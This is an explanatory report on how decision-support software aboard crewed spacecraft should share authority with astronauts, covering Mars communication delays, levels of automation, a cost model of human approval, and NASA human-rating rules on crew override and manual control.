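# Human-AI decision support aboard crewed spacecraft: transparency, predictable behaviour and authority boundaries

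## Why crews need onboard decision support, and what it does

Decision-support software aboard a crewed spacecraft helps astronauts notice that something has gone wrong, work out why, and predict what will happen next. It can also recommend a response, but a person makes the decision. Crews in Earth orbit need little of this software because a large team on the ground does most of the work for them in real time. A crew near Mars could wait most of an hour for the same team's answer. That delay is the main reason to put an assistant on board. It also makes the assistant harder to design, because the people best able to catch a mistake in its advice can't respond quickly.

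### What Mission Control does today

NASA's Mission Control has 15 to 20 system experts in its front room, each responsible for one discipline. The back rooms and the engineers of the Mission Evaluation Room bring the daytime total to more than 80, according to *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024). Astronauts on the International Space Station (ISS) typically cannot see the telemetry, the stream of sensor readings, that these people watch (Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*). Engineers on the ground also diagnose problems. They form hypotheses and test them, sometimes by sending commands to the station without the crew's knowledge, and they direct the crew when a test requires physical work.

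Diagnosing a spacecraft fault can depend on one person's memory. In *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations*, Wu, Parisi and colleagues describe the launch of Apollo 12, when lightning struck the rocket twice in the first minute and cabin alarms indicated a complete failure of electrical power. One controller recognised the jumbled numbers on his screen from an old test and realised that only the signal-conditioning equipment was at fault. Mission Control told the crew to switch that equipment to its secondary power source, which restored normal readings.

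The ground also helps to plan the crew's activities, within flight rules that settle in advance matters such as when to abort. For medical care, astronauts on the ISS rely on flight surgeons on Earth, and CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, describes resupply and evacuation as part of the same safety net. Dunn (2026) reports in *'We are so excited to be back'* that four station crew members came home early after one of them fell ill, and their replacements launched in February 2026. A crew on the way to Mars cannot come home early, and medical decisions shift to the crew. Google and NASA have built a proof of concept for that situation, the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, which Google Cloud describes as an automated system to help astronauts diagnose and treat symptoms.

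Urgent faults are common enough to plan for. Wu and colleagues counted 362 anomalies on the 11 crewed Apollo missions, 35 of them serious enough to need urgent diagnosis by an expert. For the ISS, Buckland and colleagues give an average of 1.7 such events a year, and three to four a year while the station was new. At the average rate, a Mars mission of two and a half years would have about four, though this is only a rough guide because a Mars ship would be different and much newer.

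### What distance costs

A radio signal travels at the speed of light, $c$, so a message across a distance $d$ takes $d/c$ to arrive. If the ground needs a time $g$ to work out its reply, a crew that asks a question waits

$$W = \frac{2d}{c} + g$$

McBrayer, Chai and Judd, in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, computed the one-way delay $d/c$ for four possible missions leaving Earth in 2039. In all four, it peaked at 21 to 22 minutes, between 400 and 500 days into the flight. At 22 minutes, $W$ is 44 minutes plus the time the experts need to think.

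*Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) describes a point during Apollo 13 when controllers believed that one of the ship's fuel cells had 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data, which normally took about 20 minutes. The ground shortened the procedure as it went along and talked the crew through it. With a one-way delay of 22 minutes, the power would have run out before Earth learned of the problem. Even if the ground had replied instantly ($g = 0$), the answer would have arrived within 18 minutes only if the ship was within nine light-minutes of Earth, a little farther than the Sun. At nine light-minutes, the crew would have had no time left to act on it.

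A communication delay disrupts a conversation more than it does a single question. In the short transcript excerpt that Parisi and colleagues reproduce, the crew asks for an answer or a confirmation five times. At 44 minutes each, five such exchanges in sequence would take three hours and 40 minutes.

Contact also stops altogether when the Sun comes between the ship and Earth. Each of the four missions loses contact once, for two to three weeks, assuming the link fails when Mars or the ship appears within 2° of the Sun. For a crew at Mars, the outage averages about 3 days with a limit of 1° and 67 days with a limit of 10°. Some radio bands work closer to the Sun than others. A relay spacecraft off to one side of the Sun could keep the link open, but it would add about five minutes to the delay each way.

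Parisi and colleagues (2023) used past ISS and Apollo incidents to estimate which jobs have to move on board as the communication delay grows. Their thresholds are notional because no crew has flown with a longer delay than Apollo's.

| Round-trip delay | What changes |
|---|---|
| Near zero (ISS) | The ground commands the vehicle and can step in at once |
| About 3 seconds (Apollo) | The crew does the piloting |
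| 5 to 10 seconds | The ground starts to lose effective oversight of what the crew is doing |
| 1 to 5 minutes | The crew makes some time-critical decisions alone |
| About 10 minutes and more | The crew handles all immediate responses; the ground plans and analyses |

Parisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 22 papers on work under communication delay and found only four on problem-solving at Mars-like distances. All four used a one-way delay of five minutes, and none tested 22 minutes. In a 2014 laboratory study by Fischer and Mosier, summarised by Karasinski (2025), teams took longer to repair failures under delay, but teams without a delay may have been more prone to incorrect repairs. A quick answer from the ground is therefore not necessarily right, but a reply that takes 44 minutes would still miss an 18-minute deadline. Nobody has measured how well a small crew would do in Mission Control's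 place.

### One fault, step by step

Buckland and colleagues divide the response to a fault into detecting it, diagnosing it, deciding on an intervention and performing it. For software, the decision step needs to be divided further, because a tool may list options without forecasting their results, or forecast results without recommending anything. The example below applies an imaginary tool to a real fault, the 2013 cooling failure on the ISS that Parisi and colleagues reconstruct in their 2023 paper.

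1. *Detect.* The pump in one of the station's cooling loops shut itself down on a low-temperature warning, and about 30 alarms sounded. A tool could trace them all to the one stopped pump.
2. *Diagnose.* Controllers restarted the pump and commanded a flow control valve to bypass the cooling completely. Half an hour into the incident the loop was still too cold, so they began to troubleshoot the valve, while engineers went through historical and manufacturing data that existed only on the ground. A tool would need that data on board, along with its provenance (where each item came from, when, and how good it is), to rank the possible causes.
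3. *Compare options.* The other loop could not carry the full load. Controllers had to choose which systems to switch off and which to move to contingency cooling. A tool could set out the workable combinations and what each would cost the crew.
4. *Predict.* For each combination, a thermal model could estimate how long the remaining equipment has before it overheats.
5. *Recommend.* The tool puts one option first and gives its reasons.
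6. *Execute.* A person, or software with a person's approval, sends the commands.
7. *Verify.* The pump restarted as commanded and the loop stayed cold. A tool that checked only whether the command had gone through would have reported success.

The seventh step leads back to the second. Wu and colleagues found that work on unanticipated faults rarely goes through such stages in order, and more often backtracks and repeats them. This fault took four shifts of operators and engineers 12 days of round-the-clock work, which ended with a spacewalk to replace the pump module.

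Parisi and colleagues then imagine the first two hours of the same failure with a 20-minute one-way delay. Two astronauts restart the pump, one doing the steps and the other checking them, while two more decide what to switch off. Ground controllers would not send commands without knowing the ship's current state. All four astronauts are busy from the first alarm, and four is the minimum crew in the plan McBrayer and colleagues describe. Under that plan, two of the four spend 30 days on the Martian surface. If the pump stopped then, the two in orbit would have twice the work and no direct radio contact with their crewmates for much of each day.

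### Fault protection, planners and language models

"AI on board" can mean very different programs. *Conventional fault protection* follows fixed rules: when a reading crosses a limit, the software carries out a preset response. The automatic pump shutdown in 2013 is an example. *Safing* is a response that puts a system into a safe state while people look for the cause. Engineers can specify and test every such response in advance. But the rule reacts to a reading regardless of its cause, which is why a false ammonia alarm shut off ventilation on the ISS in 2015.

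*Planning software* takes a set of tasks and searches for a schedule that fits the available resources and constraints. After a cooling failure, it could reschedule the crew's day around the equipment that still works. The plan may be unworkable if people entered the constraints incorrectly or left some out.

*Language-model assistants* answer questions asked in ordinary words, look up procedures and explain readings. They can handle situations that no rule covers, but they can also give fluent but false answers. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) addresses this by having a language model talk to the crew and request information, while separate rule-based programs keep the official record, rank the possible causes and carry out consequential commands. Conventional fault protection runs in parallel,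 so the conversation does not delay it.

### The basic terms

*Transparency* is how far a tool shows the information it has, its reasoning, its confidence and its predictions. A message such as "Replace the pump" has almost none. "The valve is probably stuck, because the loop stayed cold after the bypass command; a sensor fault would look the same" has much more and gives the crew something to check.

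*Trust calibration* is the match between how much a person trusts a tool and how reliable it is in the case at hand. An astronaut trusts the tool too much if they accept its diagnosis of a coolant valve, on which it has hardly any data, because it diagnosed ten electrical faults correctly. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. A crew shows this bias if they move on when the tool reports that the coolant loop is recovering, although the temperature gauge in front of them is still falling.

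An *authority boundary* is a fixed rule that sets which actions the software may take alone, which need approval, and who must approve them. For example, the software might be free to restart a pump but need the commander's consent to switch off a laboratory. *Final authority* is the power to approve, change or stop an action without being overruled by the software. If the commander halts the pump restart halfway, the software cannot resume it on its own.

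An *irreversible action* is one whose effects the crew cannot undo with the time and resources they have. Venting a gas supply into space is a clear example. Whether an action is irreversible can also depend on the crew's distance from Earth. Buckland and colleagues note that when an ISS crew fits a spare part, the ground can send up another at the next opportunity. If a crew on the way to Mars fits its last spare pump, the physical task is the same, but nobody can replace the spare.

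### The conservative principle

Most designers in this field accept some version of a rule that Wang (2025) states in *Space AI*, a survey of artificial intelligence in spaceflight. Software may carry out well-understood routine actions within limits people have set beforehand, while "irreversible or ethically sensitive decisions remain under human control". Wang also says the system should be transparent, showing the evidence behind an alert, the plausible alternatives and the expected consequences of each. The survey's examples of advice that needs this explanation are a proposal that the crew shelter during solar activity and a change to the environmental control settings. Wang expects this approach to calibrate trust better, reduce *automation surprise* (an automated system doing something its operator did not expect or cannot explain) and keep accountability with the crew, who carry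 the responsibility.

The passage cites no experiment or flight record for any of these benefits. It also reserves grave decisions for humans without settling what should happen when they are asleep, ill or too slow. Doing nothing can be irreversible too, as it would have been on Apollo 13 once the fuel cell ran down. Lopez-Francos and colleagues make an explicit exception for safing that people have approved in advance, but those people must decide before they know the details of the emergency.

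The principle combines several claims, so no single kind of evidence can settle it. Theory can identify the conditions under which human approval improves the outcome, given that humans err and take time. Written requirements, above all the rules for human rating (the certification that a space system is fit to carry people), show what agencies already insist on, but not whether it works. Flight history includes real emergencies, but only a few, and they involved older kinds of automation. Prototype designs show whether engineers can build the kind of interface Wang describes, and software tests show whether an assistant keeps to its limits over many runs. The most direct evidence on the claim about trust comes from laboratory experiments, which can vary transparency while holding the task constant, and from analog missions, in which a crew lives in isolation on Earth under spaceflight-like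 conditions. Trials in orbit involve actual astronauts in space, but very few of them. Astronauts' opinions show what the eventual users would accept.

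## Theory: when a human should approve a machine's action

A person who has to approve a machine's actions can stop its mistakes, but can also refuse good advice or answer too late for it to be useful. Whether approval helps depends on which of these effects is larger, and that varies by action. It also depends on what "approval" means, because people use the word for several different arrangements.

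### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which looked at how people should control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Its ten levels range from a machine that gives no help to one that ignores its operator. The table paraphrases the version in Dekker and Woods's *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a study of air traffic control.

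| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
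| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

A decision-support tool works at levels 2 to 4, or at level 5 if it can also send the commands a person has approved. The scale is useful, but its levels don't all measure the same thing. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, the step from 5 to 6 changes what happens if the person doesn't respond, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. A single number also cannot describe a program that does all of the diagnosis but none of the repair.

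*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Two programs from the 2013 cooling failure, one real and one imaginary, have almost opposite levels of automation across these stages.

| Stage | The pump's automatic shutdown | An imaginary diagnostic assistant |
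|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | High: monitors the temperature | High: collects telemetry and past records |
| Analyse | Very low: compares a reading with a limit | High: ranks causes and forecasts temperatures |
| Decide | None at the time: engineers chose the response years before | Medium: puts one option first and lists the others |
| Act | Full: stops the pump | None: a person sends the commands |

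The assistant's profile makes sense because a wrong command changes the ship at once, whereas a wrong diagnosis has no effect on the ship until somebody acts on it. Before then, a gauge reading or a colleague may contradict the diagnosis. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that designers judge each choice first by its effects on people's workload, situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next), complacency and loss of skill, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

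The stages are less separate in practice than in theory. An astronaut who sees only one diagnosis, without alternatives or evidence, has very little left to decide, even if the software cannot operate a valve. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match observations in real plants. The stages are therefore useful for describing a design, but it is doubtful that they can predict how well a crew will perform with it.

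### Consent and exception

Levels 5 and 6 of the scale differ in what the machine does when no one responds. At level 5, *management by consent*, it acts only after a person approves, while at level 6, *management by exception*, it acts unless a person stops it.

Dekker and Woods trace management by exception back more than a century, to business. They quote Frederick Taylor's 1911 advice that managers should see only short summaries in which an assistant has already marked the unusual items. When industrial control became automatic, engineers gave the job of marking unusual items to a computer.

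It is hard to decide what counts as unusual. Dekker and Woods distinguish an *anomaly*, a process behaving abnormally, from an *exception*, a judgement that whoever is handling the anomaly is handling it badly. A stuck coolant valve is an anomaly. If the software keeps restarting the pump when the valve is the real problem, that is an exception, and the supervising astronaut needs to notice it. A temperature limit can detect the stuck valve, but no simple limit can detect that the software is handling it badly.

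Dekker and Woods taught working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. The participants then worked together through invented incidents, such as a communications failure or a loss of cabin pressure. Controllers who stepped in early had little evidence to justify it and added to their own workload, but if they waited, they had to take over a situation that was already getting worse. Computer alerts did not remove this dilemma, because the designer had to choose a threshold for them, and the alerts typically came too early or too late. Because the proposed system did not exist, the study shows where experienced people ran into trouble in invented cases and gives no accident rates. Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report of the same difficulty in newly automated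 steel plants, where supervisors could not tell how their own actions would interfere with the automatic corrections and often let problems grow.

*Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred automation that waits for explicit permission (management by consent), mostly because they wanted to stay in control. When time was short, they were busy, or the task was not critical, their preference shifted towards automation that acts unless the pilot objects (management by exception). In the same survey, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point. Pilots' stated preferences may not match how they behave under pressure. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, quotes an earlier finding by Sinaiko that operators with little to do were happy to leave decisions to the computer, but overrode it much more often when they were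 busy.

### What approval gains and what it costs

A simple model also produces the pilots' conditions (time, workload and stakes). Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them on a spacecraft. Suppose a tool recommends an action and either carries it out at once or waits for a person to approve it. The letters below are unrelated to those in the communication delay formula.

- $q$ is the chance that the advice is right.
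- $c$ is the share of wrong advice that the person catches.
- $v$ is the share of right advice that the person wrongly refuses.
- $W$ is the loss from carrying out wrong advice.
- $M$ is the loss from refusing right advice.
- $d$ is the cost of the delay while the person decides.

Software acting alone loses $W$ whenever it is wrong, which averages $(1-q)W$ per recommendation. With approval, the crew loses $W$ only when wrong advice gets past the person, but it also pays for wrong refusals and for the delay:

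$$(1-q)(1-c)W + qvM + d$$

Approval pays when this second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

$$(1-q)\,c\,W > q\,v\,M + d$$

With $q = 0.95$, $c = 0.6$, $v = 0.05$, $W = 100$ and $M = 40$, an average of 50 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The person catches 30 of them, which prevents a loss of 3,000, but also refuses an average of 47.5 of the 950 good recommendations, which causes a loss of 1,900. Per recommendation, requiring approval prevents a loss of 3.0 and causes a loss of $1.9 + d$, so it is worthwhile if the loss from delay, $d$, is less than 1.1.

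If the person becomes less careful and catches only a fifth of the wrong advice ($c = 0.2$), the saving falls to 1.0 while the loss from wrong refusals stays at 1.9, so approval does harm even if it takes no time. Without any delay, the break-even point is $c = 0.38$. It is this high, even though the person refuses only 5% of good advice, because there are 19 good recommendations for every bad one.

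With $d = 0$ the condition can be rearranged to show what belongs to whom:

$$\frac{1-q}{q} > \frac{v}{c} \times \frac{M}{W}$$

The left side is the odds that the tool is wrong. The fraction $v/c$ describes the person, and $M/W$ describes the action. Irreversible actions tend to have a large $W$, because the crew has to live with a mistake for the rest of the mission. If the crew can still carry out the action later, $M$ is small. The case for human approval is therefore strongest when an action is irreversible but can be delayed.

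For a reversible action, suppose both losses are a tenth as large, with $W = 10$ and $M = 4$. The person's judgement is unchanged, but the margin is now $0.30 - 0.19 = 0.11$. If interrupting an astronaut causes a loss of 0.5 regardless of the size of the action, requiring approval has a net benefit of 0.6 for the irreversible action and a net loss of 0.39 for the reversible one. So routine actions can be worth automating even when people judge them better than the software does.

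Delay can also outweigh everything else. Suppose an answer that comes too late causes a loss of 100, the same as a wrong action. The expected loss from delay then exceeds 1.1 if the person misses the deadline more than about once in 90 times. Even someone who caught every error and never refused good advice would prevent an average loss of only 5 per recommendation, so no approval step is justified when the expected loss from delay is greater than that. One example is an automatic launch abort, which takes a crew away from a failing rocket before anyone could discuss it.

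Bainbridge reached similar boundaries without a formula, by considering factories and power plants. If shutting down is simple and cheap, she would automate it. If a failure develops over several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and respond by hand. A failure that takes a few seconds and gives no warning needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant. For failures in between, people can sometimes "buy time" with responses they have practised until they need no thought.

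The model assigns no loss to a caught error, although the crew still has to find the right action, so it overstates the benefit of human approval. It also needs values for $q$ and $c$, which are hardest to estimate for urgent faults, where they matter most. A Mars mission can expect only a handful of these faults, far too few to show whether a tool is right 95% of the time or 80%. Finally, the model counts only outcomes, so it leaves out Wang's argument that the crew should stay accountable for grave decisions and Bainbridge's remark that the public will not accept dangerous systems with no human part in them. Either could justify human approval even where it makes the average result slightly worse.

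Transparency changes the terms that describe the person. Good evidence on the screen should raise $c$ and lower $v$. A display that moved $c$ from 0.2 to 0.6 would turn a harmful approval step into a useful one, as long as reading it took little enough time. But a polished explanation of a wrong answer could lower $c$, and any long explanation raises $d$, so whether a display helps or harms has to be tested.

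### Waiting before an irreversible step

Environmental economics offers a separate reason for caution with irreversible actions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop natural land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. Development can't be undone, so waiting lets people learn more before they give up the option of preserving the land. Their decision-maker is not averse to risk, so the added value of waiting comes entirely from the chance to learn.

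In a shipboard example, again with invented numbers, a tool reports an 80% chance that a gas supply is contaminated and recommends venting it into space. Venting clean gas would mean a loss of 100, and keeping contaminated gas in use would mean a loss of 60.

- *Vent now.* There is a 20% chance that the gas is clean, so the average loss is $0.2 \times 100 = 20$.
- *Keep the gas.* The average loss is $0.8 \times 60 = 48$.
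- *Test first.* A test takes an hour and gives the right answer nine times in ten. The crew vents only if the test finds contamination. It then vents clean gas in 2% of cases and keeps bad gas in 8%, for an average loss of $2 + 4.8 = 6.8$, plus whatever the hour costs.

Someone who compares only the first two options will vent at once. The test improves on that by $20 - 6.8 = 13.2$, so the crew should wait if the loss from an hour's delay is less than 13.2. Economists call the 13.2 the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. If the loss from the delay is 5, the net benefit of waiting is 8.2. This net figure resembles Dixit and Pindyck's "option value" in the literature on business investment. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) works out the relation between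 the two values. Quasi-option value measures the value of learning, given that one waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures the net value of keeping the choice open.

The result requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a real chance to learn. If the test were no more accurate than a coin toss, the crew would wait an hour and learn nothing. If the crew could recover the vented gas with a loss of 3, venting at once would lose $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ on average, and the test would not be worth running.

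Consulting Earth, like running a test, provides information but takes time, so the crew should do it if the answer is likely to help more than the wait harms. Ground controllers can therefore still take part in an irreversible decision despite a long communication delay, provided the fault develops slowly.

The argument supports waiting for information, but does not by itself support requiring human approval. Software could run the gas test and vent only on a positive result, capturing the full benefit of 13.2. An astronaut who taps "approve" after ten seconds adds a small delay and no information. Human approval helps when the astronaut has evidence the software lacks, such as a smell in the cabin or the memory of a repair last week, or can think of a test that nobody programmed.

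### When doing nothing is irreversible too

In the cases so far, wrongly refusing an action has done less harm than wrongly approving one. That would not have been true on Apollo 13, with its fuel cell running down, and the model represents such a case with a large $M$. If both losses are set at 100 and the other values stay the same, catching errors still prevents a loss of 3.0, but wrong refusals now add a loss of 4.75, so requiring approval does harm even when it causes no delay. The same problem complicates Arrow and Fisher's argument in environmental economics. Money spent on cutting pollution can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait, but the pollution that builds up in the meantime may also be permanent, which is a reason to act soon. A crew with contaminated gas spreading through the cabin faces the same conflict, and it should vent without the test once the hour's delay would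 cause a loss of more than 13.2.

Consent does even worse when nobody answers. Under consent, the machine does nothing, which results in a loss of $M$ whenever its advice was right. With the original numbers, the average loss is $0.95 \times 40 = 38$. Under exception, the machine acts, which results in a loss of $W$ whenever its advice was wrong, for an average loss of 5. Consent is therefore better only if $W$ is more than 19 times $M$. An action that would be catastrophic if wrong, with $W = 1{,}000$, meets this condition, but the "irreversible" action of the earlier example, with $W = 100$, does not.

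That counts against the principle that irreversible decisions should stay with humans, and the best way to address it is to reduce $M$. Pre-approved safing does this by stopping the situation from getting worse and leaving everything after that to the crew. If the ship is stable and the remaining decision can wait until morning, $M$ might fall from 40 to 2. If the crew doesn't respond, the average loss is then 1.9 under consent and 5 under exception, so consent is again the better arrangement.

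Safing also has limits, because some systems have no state that is safe for long. Bainbridge's example is an aircraft in flight, which a person or machine must keep stable because it cannot be switched off. The pump shutdown on the ISS protected the cooling loop but left the crew short of cooling, so it replaced one deadline with another. A rule that sorts commands into reversible and irreversible will go wrong in such cases. Designers have to compare the consequences of a wrong action with those of a late one, and the answer for the same valve can differ between a quiet day and an emergency.

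### Approval as a formality

Another objection is that human approval may be worth very little. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) noted that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge explains that people do such jobs badly because even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also stop checking after the machine has performed well for a long time.

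In the model, this means that $c$ tends to fall as $q$ rises, so fewer actions warrant human approval as the tool improves. Suppose a better tool is right 99% of the time and the crew, having grown used to it, catches only 30% of its errors. For the action with $W = 100$ and $M = 40$, approval now prevents an expected loss of 0.3 but causes one of about 2.0, before counting any delay. At $W = 1{,}000$, it prevents an expected loss of 3.0 and is worthwhile again.

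Bainbridge also has a deeper version of the objection, which is that a person monitoring a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make a decision, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to accept or reject the computer's.

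A person can sometimes check an answer they could not have found, because checking can be easier than finding. An astronaut who could never have worked out that a valve is stuck can still look at a gauge to see whether the loop stayed cold. Bainbridge recommends that automatic checks for human error examine the effects of an action, so that they make no assumptions about how the operator chose it. People can check a machine's actions in the same way. The effects of an irreversible action come too late for this, so the check must use a prediction that the crew can test beforehand, for instance by trying a small reversible step and seeing whether the ship responds as the tool predicted.

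She proposes that the computer reason by methods the operator can follow, at a speed they can keep up with, even if that is technically less efficient. Otherwise a person who disagrees cannot trace where the disagreement began. This is an early argument for transparency, though she acknowledges a drawback, citing a study by Ephrath in which computer help made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added work. A crew can therefore waste an approval step by checking too much as well as too little.

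Asking for fewer approvals would help with both. A crew that has to confirm forty routine commands a day will probably confirm the forty-first in the same way, even if that command vents a tank. Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a system that plants occasional false advice to keep them alert. Planted errors belong in training sessions, where they would also give designers an estimate of $c$. The laboratory studies discussed later measured how often people catch wrong advice.

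### People who rarely act

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that automation erodes the skill operators need when they have to take over. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and overshoots again. Physical skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent months watching an automatic system may now be a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a system behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual is wrong, which requires more skill than average.

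The person also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the system. Bainbridge reports that operators in manually controlled plants may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. An astronaut woken by an alarm has no time for this. On Apollo 13, which had 18 minutes of power left, that preparation could have taken all the available time. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for a slow drift until it no longer can, so the operator sees the problem only once it is out of control.

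On a long mission, $c$, $v$ and $d$ therefore change over time. An approval rule that works in the first month, with a freshly trained crew, could fail in the twentieth. Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies of factories and cockpits, and it has no figures for how quickly the decline happens. Still, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, which looked at case studies from three fields, found that the problems she described remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

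She recommends that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Where that is impossible, she recommends a simulator, which can be quite crude if it only has to teach how the system behaves but must be realistic if it has to teach fast reactions. Unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, so training should cover general strategies for working with what operators do know. She points out that drilling operators to follow procedures prepares them poorly for these faults, because they are there to handle what the procedures leave out. She expects the most successful automated systems to require the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

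This conflicts with the earlier case for automating routine work. A crew that adjusts the cooling by hand once a week loses a little efficiency each time, but the practice may determine whether they recognise bad advice about the same system when the proposed action cannot be undone. Under the simple model, the software should make the weekly adjustment, because the model treats each decision as separate and so omits the effect of practice on later ones.

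## What human-rating rules require, and the dispute over Starship's manual controls

NASA has to decide how much control to give a crew before anyone can measure how often the software will be wrong or how often an astronaut would notice the error. Its human-rating rules set out these decisions, based on what experienced engineers judged prudent. Nobody has tested the rules by comparing the safety of spacecraft flown under them with that of spacecraft built differently.

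NASA also justifies some of the rules better than others. In its current technical standard, NASA (2023) supports the rule on launch aborts with flight history. By its count, three crewed rockets had failed catastrophically on the pad or during ascent, and the two Soyuz crews survived because they had a good abort system. For the rule on crew control, NASA says only that in many scenarios "the crew improves the performance of the system", and gives no cases or figures.

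### Which rules are in force

According to NASA, two documents together give the complete picture of human rating. *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017), known as NPR 8705.2C, sets out the certification process, and NASA-STD-8719.29 contains the technical requirements. NPR 8705.2C originally held both, but in December 2023 NASA moved the technical requirements, unchanged, to the new standard because its policy no longer allows them in documents of the older type. For software, NASA's handbook for engineers adds two more documents, NPR 7150.2 and NASA-STD-8739.8.

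It is unclear from the documents which versions are current. One copy of NPR 8705.2C has an expiry date of July 2022, but NASA was still citing version C as current at the end of 2023. The published standard (NASA, 2023) has a banner calling it an unapproved draft, although its cover gives an approval date and the GlobalSpec catalogue lists it as active and most current. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) is a separate compilation for missions beyond Earth orbit.

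More changes are likely. NASA's experts submitted many comments on the 2023 text, and the agency put off addressing them until a later revision that should fit its Moon and Mars plans and its newer commercial partnerships. Until then, the 2017 requirements still apply.

### What a crew must be able to control

A crew must be able to monitor, operate and control a system if this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophic event or an abort. The rule does not require a separate control for every part. No astronaut could work the individual valves that feed propellant to an engine, so NASA suggests a throttle that moves them all together.

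NASA treats two powers separately and more strictly.

- *Override.* The crew must be able to override high-level automation, including automatic aborts and changes of mode, unless the switch to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.
- *Manual flying.* The crew must be able to control the ship's flight path and attitude (the direction it points) by hand. NASA makes an exception for roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch if the rocket has so little structural and thermal margin that a pilot could only follow the automatic guidance anyway. The rule also doesn't apply when there is nothing to steer, for example under parachutes.

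For manual flying, the minimum is that the crew can bypass the guidance software and command the flight control system directly. A separate flight control system would be better. Choosing from options the software generates, such as three landing sites, does not count as manual control in NASA's sense.

The ship must also be easy to fly. Unless a failure has degraded the controls, it must score 3 or better on the Cooper-Harper scale, which pilots use to rate aircraft handling from 1 (best) to 10. Pilots must have instruments, video or windows that show what the ship is doing, and engineers must check in a cockpit that these are adequate.

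### When the software must act first

During launch, the spacecraft must monitor its rocket and automatically start an abort when it detects an impending catastrophic failure, because nobody would have time to approve one. The crew and ground controllers must also be able to start an abort, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system.

An abort is irreversible because it separates the crew from their rocket and ends the mission. NASA requires software to start it without waiting for permission. This is management by exception, which is also the recommended approach under the approval model when the deadline is this short.

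NASA's standard requires that the crew have the means to intervene, unless intervening would itself be catastrophic. It does not require software to wait for a person's consent before an irreversible action. The rules therefore support the part of the conservative principle that gives humans final authority, but not the stronger idea that a human must make every irreversible decision.

The rules require a lander to be able to "autonomously" abort its descent to the Moon and return to Earth. NASA uses *autonomous* to mean independent of Earth and *automated* to mean controlled by machine, so a crew that flies home by hand after its radio fails is operating autonomously. NASA also requires every function whose loss would be catastrophic to work without Mission Control. A Mars ship would need this independence for most of its flight.

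### Failures, slips and two-step commands

A crewed space system must survive at least one failure without a catastrophe. Some hazards, such as the rupture of a pressure vessel, are exempt if engineers control them with approved safety margins. Emergency equipment does not count towards the requirement, because a fire can overwhelm an extinguisher.

A second copy of the same equipment may not be enough, because conditions the designers did not foresee can make both copies fail in the same way. A *dissimilar* backup works on a different principle. For instance, the Soyuz capsule can fall back on a simpler ballistic re-entry if it loses its main attitude control.

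NASA applies similar reasoning to operator error. The design must tolerate at least one inadvertent action by any operator, on board or on the ground. It must still do so after any single system failure, under a requirement that NASA's *HR-34* explains for software developers.

Engineers can meet such requirements with *inhibits*. An inhibit is a barrier, such as a closed valve, an open relay or a software lock, that blocks a hazardous function until someone removes it. With a *two-step command*, a person must remove two inhibits separately, typically by arming the function and then firing it. The destruct system that ground officers can use to stop a stray rocket works this way. NASA lets each programme decide whether the "arm" or the "fire" command should trigger the crew's abort.

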